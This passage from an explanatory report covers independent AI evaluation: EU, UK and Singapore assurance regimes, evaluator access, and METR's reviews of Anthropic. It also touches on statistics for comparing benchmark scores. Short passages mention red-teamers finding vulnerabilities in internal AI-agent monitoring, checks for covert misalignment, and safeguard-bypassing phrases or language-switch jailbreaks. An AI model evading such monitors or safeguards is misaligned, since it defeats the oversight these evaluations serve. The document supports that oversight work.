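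The amendment also postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to slow progress in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

Products already on sale are exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without new certification until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid a conformity assessment for years, which gives providers a reason to release products just before the deadline. The exemption will be less useful to providers whose AI products need frequent redesign.

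There may also be too few notified bodies when the duties begin. The amendment lets bodies already approved under product law assess high-risk AI for 18 months, under certain conditions. The amendment took effect in late July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so the permission expires around the end of January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in products start. Bodies that want to continue will need designation under the AI Act. To speed this up, the amendment lets new applicants use a single application for the AI Act and the relevant product law, where the product law provides for one.

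### The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The second track covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security rules.

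Developers that sign the safety chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Illinois audit law leaves this kind of testing optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the rules, there are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as one already proven safe.
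- The developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

To qualify, evaluators must have relevant technical expertise, from academic or professional work, and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. A university group could therefore qualify as easily as an audit firm.

Both exceptions could cover many models. For the first, developers judge whether two models are similarly safe partly by comparing benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two models with the same scores can behave differently on long tasks or under attack, so this exception suits a minor update better than a new model. The second exception depends on how hard the developer looks for an evaluator. A developer that offers two weeks' notice and a low fee may well find nobody, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that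 was a reasonable effort.

The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators whom developers choose. It can do this to check whether a provider complies with the act or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, explains how these evaluations work.

The Commission first issues a decision that specifies what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it, up to everything that the provider's own employees can use. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. By contrast, CAISI and AISI have to negotiate access to unreleased models.

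The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or appoint members of the act's scientific panel directly. When it judges their independence, it must consider:

- whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider
- whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before
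- whether they have had contracts with the provider in question, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

This test is broader than the one in Illinois, and would probably cover the consultant who reviews safeguards she designed. It could also count against many of the best evaluators, because people usually learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them. But the Commission only has to "take into account" these ties, so it can still appoint someone who has them. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt.

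The European Union's *Article 101* (2024) allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses access or breaks the act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company Larkspur, with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

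### Britain's plan for a market

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the British government's plan. It was published by DSIT, then the department for science and technology, and covers AI across the economy, including banks' lending software, while AISI concentrates on frontier models. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which it valued at £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party firms make up only a small part of that market. DSIT thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption.

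DSIT names four problems that hold those firms back:

- **Quality:** buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Some certifications in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor. DSIT also cites research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- **Skills:** assurers need some mixture of machine learning, law and governance, but nobody has settled which mixture. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and rarely practical.
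- **Information access:** clients hold back information to protect their secrets, or because they don't realise how risky their systems are. Others could hand over more than the assurer needs.
- **Innovation:** assurers need new methods as AI changes, but investors have little incentive to pay for them, and developers and assurers have few places to work on them together.

The first problem makes the others harder to solve. If buyers can't recognise careful work, a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one, so it has less reason to pay for training or better tests.

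DSIT considered three ways to help buyers. One was to certify or register individual assurers who have the right skills. Another was to certify processes, so that a firm could show, for example, that it tests for bias in a recognised way. The third was to accredit whole firms as competent.

It decided that the market wasn't ready for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put off many firms. Certification could also suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and make it harder for a firm to change the method later. Few standards exist for accrediting firms, and their services differ so much that general requirements would be hard to write.

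DSIT therefore chose to start with people. It wants a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first, then a certification or registration scheme, perhaps beginning with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. Starting with people makes sense while methods are changing, because a good auditor can learn a new test without waiting for someone to revise a certified procedure. But certifying an auditor doesn't guarantee a good audit. If a client gives a well-qualified auditor only three days and no logs, her report won't help buyers much.

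*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also proposes certifying firms, at least those that evaluate AI in critical national infrastructure such as power and water. AISI would help to set the requirements, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. This narrower scheme avoids some of DSIT's objection because the requirements would only have to fit one part of the market, but it would still need standards that hardly exist yet.

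### Britain's money and progress

The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute. NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the fund.

The centre may take most of the £11 million fund. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives NPL £10.5 million before tax over four years. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. If all the money comes from the fund, only about £500,000 is left for anyone else. In September 2026, *One year on* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association techUK, was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". Assurance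 firms could also benefit through the centre, which has to help industry develop and check new assurance products.

The group meant to build the profession began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and its members include UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the group should produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and requirements on information access in its first year, by about mid-2027. It is also considering a professional register.

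Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that the government broke up DSIT in July and divided its work among other departments. The plan survived, and at the end of November Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described it as well under way, though Buckley works for techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Two months earlier, techUK had acknowledged that the field still had no agreed skills framework or professional body, so British buyers still have to judge assurers for themselves.

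None of this gives Britain more power over frontier developers. AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it can easily lose access. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore began by testing real products. In February 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Organisations volunteered, and the pilot matched 17 deployers (organisations using generative AI or about to) with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered 10 industries, including banking and healthcare.

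The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out four requirements. Each application had to be live or intended for release. The testing had to be technical, not just a review of the deployer's procedures. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. Testers also had to examine the whole application, whether or not they tested the underlying model separately.

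An invented example shows why the last rule matters. A hospital uses an AI tool to summarise patients' records before an operation. The tool searches the records for relevant pages and gives them to a model, which writes the summary. If the search misses a page about a penicillin allergy, the model can summarise everything it receives perfectly and still leave out the allergy. A benchmark of the model's ability to summarise would not reveal the problem. The hospital would find it by testing the finished summaries, but would also need to examine the search results to know what to fix.

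The pilot's participants reached similar conclusions. The AI Verify Foundation recommends testing at points inside an application as well as at the end, and considers this essential for AI agents. Other lessons were:

- Deciding what to test took considerable work. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their industry or use, and harmful content.
- Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications that served outside users. They mostly used test data designed for the particular application. Many added deliberate attacks or simulations to cover unusual cases.
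- No participant had the right test data to hand. People and AI had to create realistic, hostile and unusual cases.
- People alone can't mark enough answers, so testers also used AI models as judges, which need the human checks that the international network recommends.

These lessons go beyond the official guidance on benchmarks, but they come from companies that volunteered for a pilot lasting about three months. Companies with something to hide were unlikely to join, and 12 of the 17 applications served only internal users. The pilot shows how outsiders can test a whole application, but it didn't measure whether tested applications later caused fewer problems than untested ones.

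Singapore made the matching permanent on July 7, 2025, when it launched the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes it as an ongoing scheme that connects builders and deployers of generative AI with specialist testers. It aims to make adoption easier, inform testing standards and help an assurance market grow. Participants in the pilot also asked for an accreditation framework for testers, which neither the pilot nor the sandbox provides.

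### Who decides, who sees and what follows

| Arrangement | Who triggers an evaluation? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The law, before sale | The provider, which usually assesses itself or otherwise picks a notified body | The provider, any notified body and regulators | The provider must fix the system before selling it |
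| EU code of practice | The code, if the developer has signed it and no exception applies | The developer | The developer and the AI Office | The developer reconsiders whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission can investigate |
| The Commission's own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, and the provider if the Commission proposes a fine | Required changes, a fine or, in urgent cases, a block on sales |
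| British assurance market | A company or its customer | Usually whoever pays | Whoever the contract allows | The client decides, unless a regulator for that industry steps in |
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | A company that volunteers | The organisers match deployers with testers | The deployer and tester, while the public got case studies from the pilot | The deployer decides |

The Commission's own evaluations are the only ones in which the company can neither refuse nor choose the evaluator. They are likely to be rare, because each one needs a formal decision, suitable experts and months of work. Their main effect may be on companies that the Commission never evaluates. A developer has a stronger reason to report its own results honestly if it knows the Commission could repeat its tests with full access and with logging turned off.

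Singapore's organisers have much less power but have published more about how the testing went, including a case study for each of the 17 applications. Companies are probably more open about a test when nobody will fine them for the result, although they also choose which applications to submit.

For many ordinary products, the three systems differ less in practice than in law. An outsider normally tests the product before sale only if a company wants the test. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant suspects that it is biased. In the EU the software is high-risk, but from December 2027 the provider can carry out the conformity assessment alone. A British employer can hire an assurance firm to test the software, but has no official way to know whether the firm is good. An employer in Singapore can apply to the sandbox if the software uses generative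 AI. The European applicant has one advantage, because the provider must have documented its assessment and a regulator can demand to see it.

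## What access do evaluators need, and who controls what they publish?

A regulator with legal powers can demand an AI company's records. Most other evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them, and the company often has some control over what they publish. How much access they need depends on which claim they want to check.

### Seven kinds of access

The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

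| Access | A claim it lets an evaluator check | A claim it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface (sending requests and reading answers, as any user can) | The released model refuses a particular set of dangerous requests | The model lacks the ability to do what it refused |
| A version without safeguards | The model can't complete a given hacking task | The safeguards on the released version would stop an attacker |
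| The model's written reasoning and logs of its actions | The model solved a task without finding the answer online | The written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer |
| Weights | A little further training won't remove the safeguards | The company protects the weights from thieves |
| Internal documents | The company's conclusion follows from its evidence | Staff follow the procedures that the documents describe |
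| Staff interviews | The people responsible for a safety check know what to do if the model fails it | The check catches most problems |
| Internal deployments (models at work inside the company) | The company's monitoring catches an AI agent that misbehaves | The model behaves the same way in a customer's product |

Evaluators can have one kind of access without another. For example, anyone can download an open model's weights without knowing why its developer thought the model was safe to release.

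The public interface is enough for many ordinary evaluations, such as testing whether a chatbot answers tax questions correctly. It is much less useful for assessing catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on the EU's draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations, argued that testers need access to a model's weights and infrastructure to find some systemic risks. More access can also correct a false alarm by showing, for example, that a model succeeded only through a shortcut.

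Evaluators who read a company's documents can find mistakes that no test of its model would uncover. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising a staff survey. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

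Interviews help evaluators interpret records, though employees can disagree. Brinsa reports that when METR asked Anthropic's researchers why their work had sped up, one described trying far more ideas with AI's help, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Evaluators can check some claims only if they have access to a company's internal systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published similar work on OpenAI's monitoring, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. A tester with a customer's account couldn't have found these flaws, because customers don't interact with the monitoring systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes analysing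 developers' internal incidents and checking whether training might suppress the evidence of worse misalignment.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1, which they recommend as a starting point for frontier AI in general, auditors can mainly judge the properties of one system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

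At levels 3 and 4, auditors would assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. They could rule out significant deception only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they want leading developers to try level 3 methods first.

Deception is hard to rule out because a company can mislead an auditor with accurate records. For example, a developer could train models in three data centres but hand over complete, accurate logs from only two. To catch the omission, auditors would need evidence the developer doesn't control, such as a supplier's record of how many chips it delivered. They could then check whether the logged training runs account for all of the chips.

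Because audit conclusions go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of checking: periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as governance; additional audits after a major release or serious incident; and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

### Minimum conditions for an evaluation

Access is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to use it or can't publish what they find. AEF-1, a standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them under four headings: access, resources, analytic autonomy and methodological transparency.

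Evaluators must at least be able to choose their queries as they test, and ideally they can also examine the model's internals. An evaluator limited to questions agreed in advance could not follow up on a suspicious answer.

Evaluators need resources, meaning enough computing power to explore and repeat tests and enough time to be thorough. How much time is enough depends on the claim being tested. The 10 business days METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1 might be plenty for rerunning a hacking benchmark, but are probably too few to search for a behavior that appears once in a million conversations.

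Under analytic autonomy, evaluators decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results, so a contract can't let a developer delete the worst finding from the summary. Methodological transparency means readers can learn how the evaluators reached their conclusions.

AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation but not the quality of the evaluators, so an incompetent evaluator could satisfy all four headings. The forum's early adopters include the non-profits METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

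Embedded evaluators need more than this, because they depend on the company every day. In September 2026, after the heads of several frontier developers had called for embedding, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

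1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publicise disagreements with each other and with its own staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they agreed to. They can speak to the board without a filter. The company can redact the published findings and evidence only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
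4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue whatever they conclude.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

Several signatories run organisations that could be embedded, so they would benefit if companies agreed. They also know from experience what a developer can do to a project it dislikes.

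The fourth condition looks hardest to guarantee. Even if a contract prevents a lawsuit and a foundation pays the salaries, the company can still choose a different evaluator next year. The fifth is easier to apply because nobody has to list every database in advance, but it assumes that the company's own risk team sees enough. If security staff keep an incident from that team, the embedded evaluators might not hear of it either.

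### The security objection

Each additional person with access gives thieves someone else to bribe or hack. A criminal or hostile government with stolen weights could run a model with its safeguards removed, and nobody could take the weights back. Even a description of how a company trains its models could help competitors. Evaluators usually have smaller security teams than the developers they study, so attackers might target them first.

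Attackers have started to target evaluators, though with little apparent damage. METR disclosed two incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

Most proposals have evaluators view sensitive information at the company so that it never leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They suggest that an AI model could summarise or analyse anything too sensitive even for that. They also point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks.

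On-site work reduces the risk of theft but makes it easier for the company to watch the evaluators. If an evaluator opens the same incident file on three consecutive days, a manager can guess what will be in the report. The European Commission's right to have logging switched off addresses this, but private evaluators would have to negotiate for a similar right. When auditors can see only an AI summary of a document, they must trust the model that read the original. They could at least test that model first on documents whose contents they know.

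The security objection is strongest for weights and training methods. It is much weaker for other evidence that companies keep private, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved a release or the number of safety staff, because this information would be of little use to a thief.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic shows how much the terms matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

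Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely, but it redacted nothing. After receiving Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a point of method, but changed none of its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

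Readers can read the eight claims in the public report and decide whether METR's objections are fair. But METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the private version. Readers have to take that judgment on trust, even though nobody censored the review. Anthropic's veto is also a problem, even though it wasn't used, because the public might never have known about the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

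Anthropic then offered better terms on October 15, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team. It said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what METR's six evaluators publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

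Redactions mattered much more in November, when METR published its assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, some from unreleased models. It didn't ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models.

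Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

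METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. This estimate of AI's contribution is one of the hardest judgements for readers to check, and it matters most for the risk, because a company whose models speed up the building of better models could move faster than anyone can test them.

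METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing and which conclusions depend on it. They can follow the argument about benchmarks and see how fragile the number is, but not whether the hidden evidence supports a figure of 2 better than 1.4. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

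The caveats also get lost easily. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but did not mention well-specified tasks.

Anthropic made the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and anyone worried about a race between developers has grounds to sympathise. But it applies to almost any good evidence about research acceleration, because evidence of how a company sped up is likely to show others how to do the same. A time limit, as in the open letter, would help with some of this evidence. For example, an unreleased model's benchmark scores are much less sensitive once the company has released a better model.

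A second evaluator with the same access would help more, because readers would have better reason to believe the figure if two groups examined the redacted evidence separately and both arrived at about 2. The full text could also go to people who can keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Evaluators can also judge the redactions themselves. METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report in March, it assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

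The November assessment probably falls between assurance levels 1 and 2. METR saw plenty of non-public information about Anthropic as a whole, but the company supplied nearly all of it. An auditor at level 4 would have had to confirm that the company left nothing out.

### Researchers whom no company invited

Outsiders find many problems by testing models without asking the developer's permission. They can do this freely with open-weight models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, and the developer took no part in three of them, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

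Closed models are riskier to study. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to do. The company can close a researcher's account halfway through a project and may threaten to sue. Few companies sue academics over such work, but the risk may reasonably lead a doctoral student with no lawyer to choose a different topic.

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't be punished. For AI research it needs two parts, one protecting researchers from lawsuits and one protecting them from losing access. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to people who follow established best practices.

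They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody has to pay. Suppose a researcher tests whether an AI agent will break into computers, and the agent breaks into a real hospital's systems. The developer can promise not to sue the researcher for violating its terms of service, but it cannot waive the hospital's claim. A law that protected the researcher from all claims would leave the hospital to bear the cost. A narrower law could protect the testing and still require researchers to contain their agents properly.

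It also matters who decides which researchers act in good faith. If the developer approves each one, it still chooses who evaluates its systems, just as it does when it invites evaluators. A university or public body could decide with less of a conflict of interest, or the safe harbour could automatically protect anyone who meets its conditions and reports what they find.

Reporting flaws requires separate rules. A researcher who discovers a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards shouldn't publish it the same day, but a company that receives the report privately might do nothing for a year. In software security, researchers give companies a fixed period to fix a flaw before publishing it. An added difficulty with AI is that the same phrase may work on models from five companies. The researcher then needs a way to warn all five, and users of the slowest company to respond could still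 be exposed when the details are published.

### Who is able to evaluate at all?

A research group with permission to test a model may still be unable to afford the tests. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. African researchers usually have to pay for model access in dollars, while their own currencies fluctuate. Processing the same amount of useful text also costs more in many African languages.

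To study this, Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and access to models that the test depends on. An organisation can have either one without the other:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator designs the test | *Dependent innovation*: it can't run or sustain the test without help (AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages) | *Constrained independence*: it designs and runs the test, but lacks the resources to expand or continue it (Lelapa AI, a South African company) |
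| Others design the test | *Extractive collaboration*: it contributes data or tasks to other people's work (Kenya's AI safety institute) | *Execution without design*: it runs tests that others designed (the EU's AI Office) |

They then ask on what terms the evaluator gets its resources, whether these are good enough for the purpose, and whether the evaluator could choose, run, publish and repeat the test without anyone's approval.

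Kenya's part in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by the international network of government institutes shows why the distinction matters. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and labelled data in Kiswahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. The report credits them as co-authors. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, though that doesn't prove it couldn't have. But in all three of the network's published joint exercises, the institutes that led were also the ones that ran the models, and most of the other members were from rich countries too.

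Adan and colleagues also examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure were at most partially independent. This is partly a matter of definition, since the framework counts secure access to infrastructure as part of independence. The sample is also small and comes from published documents, which may not record who did what. The more useful finding is that African groups often supplied the language expertise and the tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the evaluation framework and the machines.

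If nobody in a country can test models locally, some faults will probably go unnoticed there. A model might refuse to write a scam message in English but write it in Kiswahili. Evaluators in London could test for that if someone suggested it, but they would be less likely than evaluators in Nairobi to know which scams are common there, or to check again after the next update.

Developers and cloud companies offer researchers free credits, which let more people take part. Adan and colleagues count these credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, but they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. With a three-year grant, for example, a laboratory in Nairobi could test every new open-weight model in Kiswahili and publish whatever it found, though it would still need the developer's permission for closed models.

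## How can a reader tell whether an evaluation was done well?

An evaluator with full access can still choose the wrong test, run it badly or claim more than the result supports. Readers without access to the model can catch many of these mistakes by asking four questions.

### Four questions

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model repaired 62 of 100 faulty computer programs.

A good evaluation has *validity*, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. If a test of software repair marks each fix with a few automatic checks, a model might pass the checks without repairing the fault. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, and warn that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in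 its July guide that automatic marking can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily mark. Validity also depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital that wants a model to repair its 20-year-old billing system may learn little from a test that uses short programs from public websites.

An evaluation is *reliable* if repeating it would give the same result. A score can change when the evaluator repeats the same tasks, draws new tasks of the same kind or changes the marker. A reliable test can still be invalid, for example if a marking program wrongly rewards long answers every time.

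A reader can check whether the evaluator got the model to do its best, which is called *elicitation*. This matters most when the conclusion is that a model can't do something dangerous, because a poor prompt or a missing tool produces the same reassuring score as a real lack of ability. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if the setup was clumsy. A buyer, however, needs a score from ordinary use, without weeks of expert tuning.

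Finally, a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the result. If a model repaired 62 of the 100 programs in a test, saying that it could do most of a programmer's job is a much larger claim, which depends on how much of the job consists of repairing small faults that someone else has already found. It also helps to ask which score would have led the evaluator to the opposite conclusion, because if no score would have, the test wasn't evidence for the conclusion.

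### 62% against 55%

A second evaluator tests the same model on 100 other faulty programs of the same kind and reports 55%. The two evaluators' results may differ even if neither made a mistake.

Each set of programs is a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

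- For the first evaluator, √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.
- For the second, √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 points.
- For the difference between them, √(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7.0 points.

The gap of 7 points is therefore only one standard error. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, the two evaluators would get a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 21 points. Each evaluator would have needed about 380 programs for a gap of 7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and about 770 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

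The gap could therefore be chance, but the evaluators may also have run different tests without realising it. Perhaps only the first let the model run each repaired program and read the error messages. Perhaps the model repaired 55 programs on its first attempt in both tests, and 7 more on a second attempt that only the first evaluator allowed. Or the first evaluator may have given half marks for partial repairs, so that 55 full repairs and 14 partial ones made 62.

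Any one of these differences could produce the whole gap. Testing more programs would make each score more precise but wouldn't remove the gap, because the evaluators would still be measuring two different things. Matching scores can also mislead, since a generous marking rule can offset the effect of a missing tool.

### What published reports leave out

Readers can check for such differences only if evaluators describe what they did. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

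One of their examples shows how a scoring rule can hide a model's improvement. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1, when the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which models must identify every correct answer. It later tested both models that way, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the improvement, so a reader of its report could have concluded that the company's models had stopped improving at a dangerous subject.

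In their results, Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria in STREAM. Eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and eight more were met only in part. No report met the other seven. No report gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions about the model's abilities. Readers therefore couldn't fully answer two of the four questions, even for some of the best-documented models of the time.

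Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons but gave no example question. Publishing one, with dangerous details removed, would have shown readers whether the test was about recalling facts or planning. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise. If a model got about half of them right, the standard error would be almost 9 percentage points.

Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot, so typical reports were probably worse. But the three reports came out before STREAM existed, and McCaslin helped write the standard. STREAM also covers only how developers describe their tests, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a bad test thoroughly.

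*Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, covers far more results in less depth. Its database holds nearly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, was missing. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those cases, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

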